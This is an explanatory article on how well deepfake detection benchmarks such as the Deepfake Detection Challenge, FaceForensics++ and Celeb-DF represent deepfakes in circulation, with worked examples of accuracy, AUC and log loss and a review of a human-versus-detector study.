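# Deepfake detection benchmarks and how well they represent deepfakes in circulation

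## What a deepfake detection test measures

A deepfake is video, audio or an image made or altered with AI so that a person appears to do or say something they did not. A deepfake detector is software that scores a clip on how likely it is to be fake. Researchers compare detectors on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of labelled fake and genuine clips with a rule for scoring detectors' performance.

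Many benchmark clips show an unknown person talking to a camera in a plain room. Deepfakes that reach the public more often show somebody famous, with a caption, and have been edited and compressed several times. A detector can do well on the benchmark clips and badly on the deepfakes in circulation, so how useful a benchmark score is depends on how closely the clips resemble what a user will encounter.

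### Kinds of deepfake

The word "deepfake" comes from the screen name of a Reddit user who in 2017 posted pornography with the actress Gal Gadot's face laid over another woman's, according to the ADL, an American anti-hate organisation. This was a face swap, in which software finds the face in every frame of an existing video, works out its pose and expression, draws a different person's face in the same pose and blends the edges into the picture. The body and background don't change. Face swapping works poorly on faces that are turned far to one side or partly covered, and it can leave faulty boundaries or mismatched lighting, as Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan note in *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (2025), a review of 826 papers.

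A lip-sync deepfake keeps real footage of the target and redraws the mouth to match a new soundtrack. Reenactment alters more of the face by transferring a filmed performer's expressions and head movements to the target. Both often come with a cloned voice, which a speech model generates from recordings of the target and can use to read any text. A cloned voice can also circulate alone, as a supposedly leaked recording or a phone call.

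In wholly generated video, a model produces every pixel from a written prompt, sometimes with a photograph added. With a face swap or a lip-sync, a fact-checker can often find the original footage and compare it with the fake, but a wholly generated clip has no original. Audio is even harder to check, according to *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026), a study of 112 fact checks by the British charity Full Fact, because experts' tools often give no firm answer on a voice, and a skilled human impersonator may have recorded it.

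Researchers disagree about what counts as a deepfake. Liu and colleagues found definitions in 659 papers, of which 95% covered the transfer of one person's identity onto another and only 6% covered the creation of people who do not exist. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), an investigation of synthetic images on social platforms, reserves "deepfake" for altered footage and classifies video generated from prompts separately. "Cheap fakes" are made without AI, by slowing down, reversing or misleadingly cutting a recording. They can deceive as well as deepfakes can, but they contain no traces of AI for a detector to find.

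### From score to verdict

A detector is trained on clips labelled genuine or fake, then tested on clips it has not seen. It typically analyses a sample of frames, often cropped to the face, and combines the results into one score between 0 and 1. Somebody has to choose a threshold, and the detector classifies clips that score above it as fake and those below it as genuine.

Take a test with three fakes and three genuine clips, and a threshold of 0.5:

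| Clip | Truth | Score | Verdict at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fake | 0.92 | Fake (right) |
| B | Fake | 0.71 | Fake (right) |
| C | Fake | 0.40 | Genuine (a miss) |
| D | Genuine | 0.55 | Fake (a false alarm) |
| E | Genuine | 0.20 | Genuine (right) |
| F | Genuine | 0.08 | Genuine (right) |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, here four out of six, or 67%. The miss rate is the share of fakes that the detector passes as genuine, here one out of three, or 33%. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of political deepfakes, calls this the "false acceptance rate". The false alarm rate is the share of genuine clips that the detector calls fake, here also 33%.

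All of these figures depend on the threshold. At 0.3 the detector also flags clip C, so the miss rate drops to zero and accuracy rises to 83%. At 0.6 it no longer flags clip D, and accuracy is again 83%, but the only error is a missed fake. A newsroom worried about airing a forgery would prefer 0.3, while a platform worried about deleting real footage would prefer 0.6. Accuracy also depends on the share of clips that are fake. If only 5% are fake, a detector that labels every clip genuine is 95% accurate.

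AUC, or "area under the curve", does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of fakes caught against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a detector scores a random fake above a random genuine clip, with ties counting half. The example contains nine pairs of one fake and one genuine clip. Clips A and B outscore all three genuine clips, and clip C outscores E and F but not D, so eight pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1.0.

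A detector with a high AUC can still give useless verdicts. Suppose a platform compresses all six clips, and the compression happens to halve every score. The order is unchanged, so the AUC is still 0.89. But the highest score is now 0.46, so with the threshold still at 0.5, the detector labels every clip real. The miss rate is 100% and accuracy is 50%. Resetting the threshold would fix this, provided the user has labelled clips compressed the same way. Lin and colleagues found that careful threshold tuning improved results but judged it beyond the average user's expertise.

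### Ecological validity

The gap between a test and the world is usually called a lack of ecological validity. Today the term broadly means the degree to which results obtained on test material hold for the material and conditions met outside the test. The psychologist Egon Brunswik, who originally used the term more narrowly, studied how people judge things they cannot perceive directly, such as the true size of a distant object, from cues they can perceive. He defined a cue's ecological validity as how well it predicts the state of the environment it stands for (Araújo, Davids and Passos, 2007). Dark clouds, for example, have high ecological validity as a cue to rain in places where rain usually follows them, and low validity elsewhere.

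Brunswik used the term representative design for the idea that experimenters should sample situations as carefully as they usually sample people. In *Psychology and the Representative Design of Experiments*, Brunswik (1956) classed work on size perception as fully representative because a student estimated the size of whatever she happened to be looking at during her ordinary day, rather than objects laid out in a laboratory. The Brunswik Society (2022) states the underlying rule that results generalise only to the circumstances the experimenter sampled.

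Later writers conflated the two ideas, and the term is now used loosely. In a US government paper on engineering publications, Pinson (2025) found that authors used "ecological validity" as a synonym for several other terms, including external validity and mundane realism, often with poor definitions or none. The broad sense is too well established to give up, but the older sense is also useful for deepfake detection because it describes how a detector fails.

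Suppose that one face-swapping program made all the fakes in a collection, and that it usually leaves a soft edge along the jaw. Of 100 fakes, 90 have the soft edge; of 100 genuine clips, 5 do. A clip with a soft edge is then fake in 90 cases out of 95, and a detector trained on the collection will learn to rely on that cue. Now suppose that a platform compresses the same clips and blurs fine detail, so that 95 of the fakes and 80 of the genuine clips have soft edges. A clip with a soft edge is now fake in 95 cases out of 175, hardly better than a coin toss. The cue's validity in Brunswik's sense has fallen sharply. In the modern sense, the benchmark lacked validity from the start. Its test clips could not have revealed the problem, because they came from the same source as the training clips and had the same soft edges.

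A distribution shift is a difference between the data a detector learned from and the data it is used on. Two causes are compression and improvements in the generators. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues found that glitches, such as a soldier with three hands, were still the most common evidence of AI in Full Fact's checks, present in 68 of the 112, but that fact-checkers see them less often than three years ago. Although a glitch is still good evidence that a clip is fake, the absence of glitches is much weaker evidence that a clip is genuine than it used to be.

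### Three meanings of context

Critics of benchmarks often say that the clips lack context. They may mean context about content, scene or circulation, and a clip can have plenty of one kind but little of the others.

Content is what is said in the clip and by whom. If a clip shows a prime minister announcing a £15 "clean water levy", a claim that Full Fact checked, a viewer can look up whether the government has such a policy and whether any newspaper reported it. A clip of a stranger talking about the weather gives the viewer nothing similar to look up. Clips of strangers saying uncontroversial things in nondescript places are low-context, and the best-known competition in the field used so many of them that researchers have described its material as having minimal context.

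The scene is what the camera records, including the number of people, their movement, the lighting and whether hands, microphones or other heads hide part of a face. Lin and colleagues observe that political deepfakes on social media often contain several people, altered backgrounds and a mixture of real and synthetic elements. Most fakes in older research collections lack these features.

Circulation covers everything that happens to a clip between when it is made and when someone watches it. People add captions or music, crop the clip, or film it off a screen, and each platform compresses it again. Circulation also includes the account that posts the clip and the comments underneath.

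People and software differ in how they can use these three. Most of the 112 fact checks relied on more than one kind of evidence. In 63 of them, the fact-checkers found something that conflicted with verified facts, such as President Maduro of Venezuela wearing different clothes from those in authentic pictures of his arrest. In 60, they relied partly on the absence of any credible report of the supposed event. A resemblance to fakes already exposed helped in 47, a statement from the person or company concerned in 32, and the record of the account that posted the item in 18. Nearly all of this evidence comes from content and circulation, and a detector that analyses only pixels and sound cannot use it. Such a detector can use glitches and perhaps watermarks, the hidden or visible marks that some generators add. Watermarks turned up in 36 checks.

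What a clip shows has little direct effect on a detector of this type, but a busy scene and heavy processing by several platforms can hide the traces it depends on. Adding context to a test may therefore make the task easier for people and harder for software. This applies to genuine clips as well as fakes. Lin and colleagues point out that the genuine videos in older collections tend to show frontal, unobstructed faces, or consenting people recorded under controlled conditions, whereas authentic political material from social media is often heavily compressed. If all the genuine clips used to train a detector are clean, it may mistake signs of compression for signs of forgery, and a benchmark whose genuine clips are also clean will then understate its false alarm rate.

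### What is known of deepfakes in circulation

Judging whether a benchmark represents the deepfakes in circulation is difficult because no census of them exists. Each existing survey starts from something that someone noticed, and its findings depend heavily on who was looking.

Political fakes are the best documented. The Full Fact sample covers 112 articles from January 2025 to March 2026, found mainly by searching the charity's website for words such as "AI" and "artificial". Politics came up in 71 of them (63%), and 58 concerned fakes that misrepresented the actions or views of prominent politicians, most often through invented announcements. Confirmed or suspected AI material made up 24% of what the charity checked in that period, compared with 8% a year earlier. But fact-checkers choose claims that are newsworthy, widespread or potentially harmful, and they tend to drop inconclusive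 investigations, so the sample leans towards politics and clear cases. Even so, they concluded unequivocally that AI was involved in only 33 of the 112, and called it "almost certain" or similar in another 13. A benchmark built from clips in circulation will have the same uncertainty in its labels.

Election surveys lean the same way by design. *Surge in election-related deepfakes* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the VPN company Surfshark counted 235 election deepfake incidents in 46 countries, 37% of them in the United States. The count was based on news coverage, which favours countries with a large press and fakes that attracted attention. *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement* (Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues) took its sample directly from social media, analysing 231 deepfakes from the months around the 2024 US election.

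A less common approach is to start with everything people post and measure how much of it is fake. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) did this for images on three platforms and found that under 6% were fake. Most of the fakes were benign or unrelated to politics, and their reach was limited. These results differ greatly from those of fact checks, but both can be correct because fact-checkers see the fakes that worry people, while a survey of a whole platform also includes jokes.

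Fraud is a large category in some collections and nearly absent from others. When Surfshark sorted the deepfake cases in the AI Incident Database, a public register built from reports of harm, fraud accounted for 31%, explicit material for 23% and politics for 22%. In the Full Fact sample, one item of 112 had scams as a topic. Public fraud typically takes the form of an advertisement in which a celebrity, politician or newsreader seems to endorse a product or investment, which Digiday's *The rise of deepfakes poses a new trust challenge for publishers* calls "impersonation for profit". Other fraud, such as attempts to pass identity checks, never reaches fact-checkers or journalists. Khalil (2025), in *Deepfake Statistics 2026*, a page by the security firm DeepStrike, cites the identity-checking company Entrust, which found deepfakes in one in five fraudulent attempts to pass its biometric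 checks.

Sexual deepfakes made without consent are the hardest to survey, because victims stay silent and researchers cannot simply collect and share the material. *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026) avoided part of this problem by checking whether each of the 5,872 sitting members of the EU national parliaments it covered could be linked to deepfake pornography. It linked 138 women and nine men to such material, about one woman in fourteen and one man in five hundred. Because the audit used a full list of members rather than complaints, its rates are meaningful for that group. However, they count people rather than clips, and parliamentarians are far more visible than most victims. For children, *Artificial intelligence*, a page from the United Nations' information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC), cites a study across 11 countries in which at least 1.2 million children had disclosed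 that someone turned their images into sexual deepfakes.

The same UN page puts pornography at 98% of all deepfake videos online. In the AI Incident Database, the explicit share was 23%. Resemble AI, a voice-cloning and detection company, identified 821 verified attacks in 1,760 news reports from the first half of 2026, and 137 of them, about one in six, involved sexual imagery, according to Khalil. Full Fact's sample contained none. These figures don't directly contradict one another, because they cover different years and count different things (videos, incidents, attacks, fact checks), but they don't support any confident statement about the overall mix. The 98% figure is the least usable because nobody has counted all the deepfake videos online. Anyone who claims that a benchmark represents "deepfakes in the wild" therefore needs to specify which deepfakes they mean.

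### The figure of eight million

One widely circulated total for deepfakes is a forecast. In February 2026, the UK government's *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes* stated that "around eight million deepfakes were shared" in 2025, compared with half a million two years earlier. An earlier government case study, *Innovating to detect deepfakes and protect the public*, gave the same two numbers but described the eight million as "projected". The trade publication Biometric Update quoted that wording in *UK government declares deepfakes 'greatest challenge of the online age'* in February 2025, only weeks into the year the projection covered. Neither government page gives a source or a method, and no published measurement supports restating the forecast as a past total.

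The eight million figure most likely comes from a company's estimate for 2023, extended by assuming steady doubling. Doubling 500,000 every six months for two years gives exactly 8,000,000. Surfshark (2025) remarked that the government's figures could mean a doubling every six months. Proofly's *The Emerging Threat Landscape 2024 2025*, a vendor's paper, presents the eight million as a projection consistent with that rate and credits the starting figure to DeepMedia, a company that sells deepfake detection. Another vendor page, Bright Defense's *Deepfake Statistics*, also names DeepMedia as the source, via Reuters. The attribution to DeepMedia is second-hand.

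Repetition has since made the source of these numbers harder to trace. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), a benchmark paper, cites the 500,000 in its introduction as an estimate. An article in Fortune (2025) credited both numbers to DeepStrike and added annual growth of nearly 900%. Khalil, writing for DeepStrike, rejects both claims, saying that the firm's page had only repeated the government's estimate and that the two numbers imply roughly fourfold growth a year.

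What is being counted has also changed. The vendors describe the 500,000 as video and voice deepfakes on social media, while the government's 2026 page defines deepfakes as fake videos, images or audio. If still images are included, eight million could be far too low. The attacks that Resemble AI traced through news reports involved 3.46 million synthetic files in six months, many of them from a single high-volume tool.

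## The Deepfake Detection Challenge: consenting actors in plain settings

The Deepfake Detection Challenge is the best-known competition in the field. Facebook (now Meta) announced it in September 2019 with Microsoft, the Partnership on AI and several universities. Facebook spent around $10 million on the challenge, Engadget reported, and had thousands of videos filmed for it.

### How Facebook made the clips

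*The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton et al., 2020) describes footage of 3,426 paid actors who all agreed to let software alter their faces. *The Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Preview Dataset* (Dolhansky, Howes et al., 2019), which accompanied an early sample, reports that the actors answered a fixed list of questions against any background they liked. They had no professional lighting or makeup. Mike Schroepfer, then Facebook's technology chief, said the company wanted to imitate the videos people share on its platforms, which they mostly shoot outdoors or at home.

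The clips vary in lighting and background, but they show much the same situation. In their review of the field, *Unmasking digital deceptions*, Singh and Dhumane (2025) describe most of them as short scenes of one person talking directly into a camera, with little of the background noise, motion blur or additional faces found in ordinary video. They add that actors who know they are being recorded may behave unnaturally.

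Most of the fakes came from a face-swapping autoencoder, the kind of program behind most public deepfakes at the time. It has one encoder, which compresses a face into a short numerical description, and two decoders, each of which learns to rebuild one person's face from such descriptions. The encoder is trained on both people, so it learns what their faces have in common, such as pose and lighting. To make a fake, the software encodes a frame of person A and runs the result through person B's decoder, which draws B's face with A's expression.

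Each pair of people needs its own model, which takes about a day to train on one graphics processor. Training a model for every possible pair among an initial 857 actors would have taken almost 1,000 processor-years. The researchers instead paired people who looked similar and trained 6,683 models, which took 18 processor-years.

They made the remaining fakes with four other face-swapping methods and kept the poor results that some of these gave, to represent low-effort deepfakes. Their official count of eight methods also includes a second resolution of the autoencoder, a sharpening filter and voice conversion. For the competition, however, they labelled a clip genuine if only the voice had been changed, which is wrong under any definition of deepfake that includes audio.

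The finished collection contained 128,154 ten-second clips of 960 of the actors, of which 23,654 were originals and about 104,500 were fakes. The training set held 119,154 clips of 486 people, 84% of them fake. A public test set held 4,000 clips of 214 other people, half of them fake, and a hidden test set held 5,000 clips of another 260 people. The researchers left the training clips unaltered but changed about 79% of the test clips, for example by blurring them, lowering the resolution or frame rate, or moving text and shapes across the picture. These changes roughly simulated what happens to a video in circulation.

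### Two collections built from online footage

Two other collections from 2019 became standard alongside Facebook's, and both used videos from YouTube. The first, *FaceForensics++* (Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2019), took 1,000 genuine videos and altered each with four methods, two that swap faces and two that transfer expressions, to produce 4,000 fakes.

Rössler and colleagues chose videos that the software could handle. Face tracking failed when a head turned more than 45 degrees or something covered part of the face. According to an early version of the paper, they searched for tags such as "newscaster", "interview" and "video blog", ran a face detector over the results and then screened the clips by hand. They kept only clips where a nearly frontal face stayed visible throughout.

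Their best detector, a neural network called XceptionNet, classified 99.4% of uncompressed frames correctly in that early version, which covered three of the four methods. Its accuracy fell to 97.5% after light compression and 85.5% after heavy compression. The researchers also built a harder test from 700 new videos, which they resized and compressed in undisclosed ways before picking one difficult frame from each. The best result on this test was 78.3%.

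Li, Yang and colleagues (2019) argued in *Celeb-DF* that the fakes in existing collections had visible seams, mismatched skin colours and blurry faces, and looked much worse than those in circulation, so high scores on them might not predict performance elsewhere. They took 590 clips from YouTube interviews with 59 celebrities and swapped faces between them with one improved method, producing 5,639 fakes. They then ran published detectors on several collections without retraining them. One version of XceptionNet had an AUC of 0.997 on the face swaps in FaceForensics++, which it was trained on, and 0.653 on Celeb-DF. None of the 13 detector versions exceeded 0.655 on Celeb-DF.

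Celeb-DF is closer to public deepfakes in that it uses famous faces. But a face swap keeps the performance of the person in the original video, so the clips show one celebrity's face on another celebrity giving an ordinary interview, not a politician announcing a false policy.

| | FaceForensics++ | Celeb-DF | Deepfake Detection Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of footage | YouTube, including news and video blogs | YouTube interviews | Commissioned videos |
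| People shown | Number unclear | 59 celebrities | 960 paid actors |
| Consent to alteration | No | No | Yes |
| Genuine clips | 1,000 | 590 | 23,654 |
| Fakes | 4,000 | 5,639 | About 104,500 |
| Methods | 4 | 1 | 8 by the organisers' count |

### Why researchers chose such material

Facebook hired actors mainly to ensure that the people in its videos had consented. Anyone who downloads a public collection of deepfakes receives false footage of real people, and people had already objected to researchers using their online photographs without permission. The problem also affected who won the competition. Synced (2020) reported that the team originally ranked first was disqualified for training its detector partly on faces from YouTube videos. The videos' licence allowed commercial use, but Facebook felt that some of the material "clearly appears to infringe third party rights". The team protested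 that nobody had explained the stricter rule in time.

Deepfakes can also target people who aren't famous. Dolhansky and colleagues wanted natural settings partly to reflect deepfakes aimed at a single, possibly private person. A dataset of only politicians and film stars would represent deepfakes of private people poorly. However, actors answering set questions also don't represent the sexual deepfakes that many private victims face.

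Reliable labels are another advantage. Someone who makes a fake knows that it is fake, and can even record which pixels changed, as Rössler and colleagues did. It may be impossible to establish whether a clip from circulation is fake, as Full Fact's checkers often found. If some labels in a test are wrong, a detector's correct answers on those clips are counted as errors.

The challenge dataset is also much larger than collections of deepfakes in circulation. Surveys of political deepfakes have typically collected a few hundred items, far too few to train a large neural network from scratch. Facebook's $10 million works out at less than $80 a clip. Rössler and colleagues found that XceptionNet became more accurate as they gave it more training images, especially when the video quality was low.

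The preference for clear faces was largely technical. Face-swapping programs and many detectors begin by locating and cropping a face, so clips where this step fails are of little use to either. For the challenge's early sample, the researchers also removed selfies and other close-ups, because one of their two methods produced obvious fakes when the face was near the camera. This made sense for obtaining convincing fakes, but it excluded a very common kind of phone video.

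Finally, constructed clips allow controlled comparisons. Rössler and colleagues applied every manipulation method to the same source videos at several levels of compression. If a detector catches fakes made with one method more often than fakes made with another, the difference can't be due to the people or the rooms. Fakes in circulation differ in many ways at once, so a detector's failure on them is harder to explain. These are good reasons to use staged clips to develop detectors and study particular weaknesses, but not to expect the same accuracy on other material.

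### The competition and the hidden test

The contest ran on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, from December 2019 to the end of March 2020. It offered $1 million in prizes and drew 2,114 teams. Teams could check their progress on the public test set, but the final ranking depended on a hidden set of 10,000 clips.

Half of the hidden set consisted of 5,000 genuine videos and deepfakes that the organisers had found online. The other 5,000 clips were made for the competition with 260 new people, and some had alterations that had not appeared before, such as a dog mask and a flower crown. Half of all the clips in the hidden set were fakes. According to Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), the organisers also added makeup tutorials, paintings and other material that might confuse a detector.

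The best entry on the public test scored 82.56%. The eventual winner, Selim Seferbekov, ranked fourth on that test and scored 65.18% on the hidden one. People usually attribute both scores to the winner by mistake.

The percentages are also unlikely to be accuracies in the ordinary sense. Meta's results page calls them accuracy, but Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Dataset* (2020) calls the same two numbers "average precision". They match neither description as well as they match the score that determined the ranking, which was log loss:

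$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

Here *n* is the number of clips and *pᵢ* is the probability that the detector assigned to the correct label of clip *i*. Lower scores are better, and a detector that assigns 50% to every clip scores 0.69. The metric penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Assigning the correct label a probability of 1% adds 4.6 to the sum, while assigning it 90% adds only 0.1.

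Seferbekov's log loss on the hidden set was 0.42798, and *e* to the power of −0.42798 is 0.6518. So 65.18% appears to be the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the detector gave to the right answer. It is not the share of clips the detector classified correctly.

A later rerun supports this reading. In *Improving Deepfake Detection by Mixing Top Solutions of the DFDC*, Trabelsi, Pic and Dugelay ran the five winning detectors on the competition-made half of the hidden set, and Seferbekov's classified 92.68% of the clips correctly. If its accuracy on the whole set had been 65.18%, its accuracy on the internet half would have been about 38%, much worse than chance. That is hard to reconcile with its log loss on that half, which was slightly better than guessing.

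| Team, in final order | Accuracy, competition-made half (rerun) | Log loss, competition-made half | Log loss, internet half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov | 92.7% | 0.198 | 0.661 |
| WM | 93.4% | 0.179 | 0.681 |
| NTechLab | 93.9% | 0.170 | 0.704 |
| Eighteen Years Old | 92.6% | 0.188 | 0.683 |
| The Medics | 90.9% | 0.216 | 0.662 |

### What the fall can and cannot show

Nearly all of the fall in score came from the internet half of the hidden clips. Converted in the same way, Seferbekov's log loss comes to 82% on the competition-made half and 52% on the internet half. The 82% is about the same as the best public score, even though the hidden clips showed new people and included new alterations.

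The 65% is thus an average over two very different kinds of material. Some later papers misreport it. For example, Khan, Artusi and Dai (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Deepfake Media Detection Using Fused Convolutional Neural Network Predictions*, gave 65% as the winner's accuracy on "in the wild" data alone, which makes the result on internet clips look better than it was.

The fall shows that very good results on unseen clips from a familiar source did not carry over to clips from elsewhere. It happened to all five winners, so the problem wasn't specific to one detector. Facebook's researchers did not isolate the cause. The internet clips may have differed from the training clips in how the fakes were made, how often platforms had compressed the footage, how the camera moved and what the genuine videos looked like. Fortune (2020) said only that there were "probably subtle differences"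 between the company's fakes and genuine deepfakes.

Accuracy can drop sharply when a detector is moved from one research collection to another, not only from a staged collection to the internet, and the size of the drop depends on the detector. Trabelsi and colleagues also tested the winners on 2,000 clips from the FaceForensics++ collection. Seferbekov's detector was 75% accurate on them, compared with 93% on the clips made for the competition, while the detector by Eighteen Years Old stayed at 92%.

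The internet half is also a poor guide to how accurately detectors identify deepfakes in circulation. Dolhansky and colleagues say only that the clips came from "various sources" and give no breakdown by platform, subject or type of deepfake. The organisers had also looked for difficult cases. They released only the half made for the competition, so outsiders can't inspect the internet clips or test newer detectors on them.

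### The claim that detectors generalise

Dolhansky and colleagues nevertheless concluded that a detector trained only on the challenge's clips can generalise to deepfakes in circulation. Their evidence was that the best models reached an AUC of 0.734 on the internet half, and that submitted detectors that did well on competition-made clips also tended to do well on internet clips.

An AUC of 0.734 is clearly better than guessing, so the detectors had learned something useful outside the collection. It was most useful for the easiest fakes. At a threshold strict enough to catch only one internet fake in ten, 98% of the clips that Seferbekov's detector flagged were fake. At a threshold that caught nine in ten, the figure fell to 54%. If half of the internet clips were fake, as in the hidden set overall, the detector also flagged about 77% of the genuine ones at that threshold.

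The winners' probabilities were of almost no use at face value on the internet half. Four of the five winners had a log loss between 0.66 and 0.69, barely better than answering 50% every time, and NTechLab's was worse than that baseline. This is compatible with the AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. About 40% of submissions to the hidden test did worse than a constant guess of 50%, and many were essentially random. Detectors that don't work fail on both halves, so including them guarantees some correlation. Among the five winners, the order was almost reversed. NTechLab had the best log loss on competition-made clips and the worst on internet clips, while Seferbekov went from fourth to first. Five detectors are too few to establish a rule, but a small lead on the staged clips evidently gave no reason to expect a lead elsewhere.

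Dolhansky and colleagues were themselves wary of test sets in which half the clips are fake. They noted that deepfakes might account for fewer than one in a million videos on a real platform, and proposed a weighted precision:

$$\text{weighted precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + \alpha\,FP}$$

*TP* is the number of fakes caught, *FP* is the number of false alarms and *α* is how many times rarer fakes are in reality than in the test. With *α* set to only 100, the submitted detectors' precision dropped steeply when they were set to catch more fakes. The organisers still ranked the entries by log loss, because the weighted precision was very small and noisy.

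So the claim holds in a limited sense, since some of what the detectors learned transferred. The same paper calls deepfake detection "still an unsolved problem", and Meta suggested in its summary that better detectors might need to consider context and provenance as well as the image itself.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

All of these scores are for detectors and fakes from 2019 and 2020. The collections contain no video generated entirely from a written prompt, and today's face swaps are made with newer programs. The collections are still in use. Meta's website offers the challenge's clips for download, a 2026 study filtered them further for a new comparison, and Singh and Dhumane list FaceForensics++ among the field's available resources. Singh and Dhumane also warn that detectors trained on the challenge's clips do well on its test set but often fail on social media video and newer kinds of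 fake.

Celeb-DF is now used mainly to train detectors that are then tested on harder datasets. *Celeb-DF++* (2025) says that people commonly train and evaluate detectors on the original, but that a single face-swapping method is not enough to test whether a detector generalises. The extension has 53,196 fakes from 22 methods, including reenactment and talking faces. Of eight detectors trained on Celeb-DF and tested on the extension, the best had an AUC of 0.83 and the other seven were between 0.675 and 0.723.

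Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, used the same pair of collections to find out how much specialised knowledge the test requires. They took DINOv3, a general-purpose image model that had not been trained to detect deepfakes, and left it unchanged. Using Celeb-DF, they trained a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the model's numerical features. It reached an AUC of 0.797 on Celeb-DF++, better than seven of the eight specialised detectors. This figure is somewhat optimistic because it comes from the best of the model's many layers, and features from a layer in the middle did no better than guessing. Even so, a detector can score well on this benchmark without any design specific to deepfakes, and Pagon and colleagues question whether the specialised detectors have learned to recognise forgery at all.

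## People and the winning detector, on clips with and without context

Most clips in the Deepfake Detection Challenge give viewers little information beyond the picture, which makes them useful for comparing people with software, because neither can look anything up. *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021; published in PNAS in 2022) used them to compare 15,016 people with Selim Seferbekov's winning detector. The study also included a few clips of political leaders, where viewers could draw on what they already knew.

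### Fifty clips of strangers

In the first of two experiments, 5,524 visitors to a public website saw fakes beside the originals and had to pick out the fakes. Of the 882 people who judged at least ten pairs, 82% scored above 65%, the figure that Groh and colleagues took as the winning detector's accuracy. This is weak evidence about whether people or the detector are better, because the 65% came from different clips, scored one at a time, and is probably not an accuracy. The researchers had also picked the 56 pairs from fakes that a detector of their own had missed.

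The second experiment compared people with the detector on the same 50 clips, 25 fake and 25 genuine, which the researchers had sampled at random from the competition's test material. Viewers saw one clip at a time, knew that half were fake, and moved a slider to show how confident they were. The researchers recruited 304 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and another 9,188 people found the experiment themselves.

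| | All 50 clips | 25 fakes | 25 genuine clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited viewers | 66% right | 57% right | 75% right |
| Winning detector | 80% right | 84% right | 76% right |

The volunteers did slightly better than the recruited viewers, at 69%. Only 13% of recruited viewers beat the detector.

Fifty clips are too few to measure a detector's accuracy precisely. The standard error of a proportion is

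$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{50}} \approx 0.057$$

A range of about two standard errors either side of 80% runs from 69% to 91%. Wilson's method, which is more reliable for small samples, gives 67% to 89%. A detector with a true accuracy anywhere in that range could plausibly have scored 80% on these clips.

Groh and colleagues contrast the 80% with an accuracy of 65% on "the full holdout dataset of 4,000 videos". The 65% is just outside the range, but the two figures aren't comparable because the 65% is the score on the challenge's larger hidden set, half of which came from the internet. The 4,000-clip set was the public test.

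The 80% may understate the detector's accuracy. In the clip-by-clip results, it was wrong on only three of the 50 clips and gave a probability of 50% on another seven, which Groh and colleagues counted as failures. Counting those seven as half right would raise its accuracy to 87%, which is compatible with the 93% that Trabelsi and colleagues measured on the competition-made half of the hidden set. The detector's AUC on the 50 clips was 0.957.

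Individual viewers were much worse than this, but their average was not. The average of the recruited viewers' answers to each clip was right on 76% of clips and had an AUC of 0.936, and the volunteers' average was right on 80%. People and the detector also failed on different clips. On the 14 clips that were grainy, blurry or dark, the detector got ten right and the recruited viewers' average got eight. The detector seemed to have trouble with clips of two people. Its accuracy on genuine clips fell by about 22 points when a second person appeared, while viewers became more accurate. This suggests that even a small change of scene can matter, but there were few such clips, and the detector's result is not statistically significant once the number of comparisons is taken into account.

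### Four clips of Kim and Putin

The researchers added two clips each of Kim Jong-un and Vladimir Putin, one fake and one genuine. The detector gave the fake Kim clip a 2% probability of being fake and the fake Putin clip 8%. On this small set, 60% of recruited viewers did better than the detector, as did 68% of volunteers who had judged at least ten clips.

Groh and colleagues think viewers probably did better than the detector because they considered more than the face. Viewers could ask whether Putin or Kim speaks English, whether the voice sounded right, and whether the man would say such a thing. Later papers, including Chen and Goh's *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), cite the study as evidence that people can outperform detectors on videos of celebrities.

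If context helped the viewers, they should have done better on the leaders than on the strangers. The published results allow a rough check. For each clip, Groh and colleagues give the average confidence that viewers placed in the right answer, so that someone who is 82% sure and right scores 0.82, and someone who is 82% sure and wrong scores 0.18. Averaging these across clips gives the following:

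| | 50 competition clips | Two fakes of leaders | Two genuine clips of leaders | All four leader clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited viewers | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Volunteers | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Winning detector | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.41 |

Recruited viewers did slightly worse on the clips of leaders than on the competition's clips of strangers, and volunteers did slightly better. Both groups did better on the fakes of leaders than on the competition's fakes but worse on the genuine clips, perhaps because famous faces simply made them more suspicious. The detector's score halved, which is the main reason people beat it on the clips of leaders.

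The detector probably failed on these clips because they came from outside the collection of face swaps it had learned from. Lack of context can't explain the failure, because the detector had no access to context on the competition clips either. A fifth clip, which the researchers showed everyone to check that they were paying attention, supports this reading. In it, an unknown man's face visibly changes shape while he warns viewers not to believe what they see. The detector put the probability that the clip was fake at 1%. It therefore missed all three fakes from outside the competition, including one that showed nobody famous.

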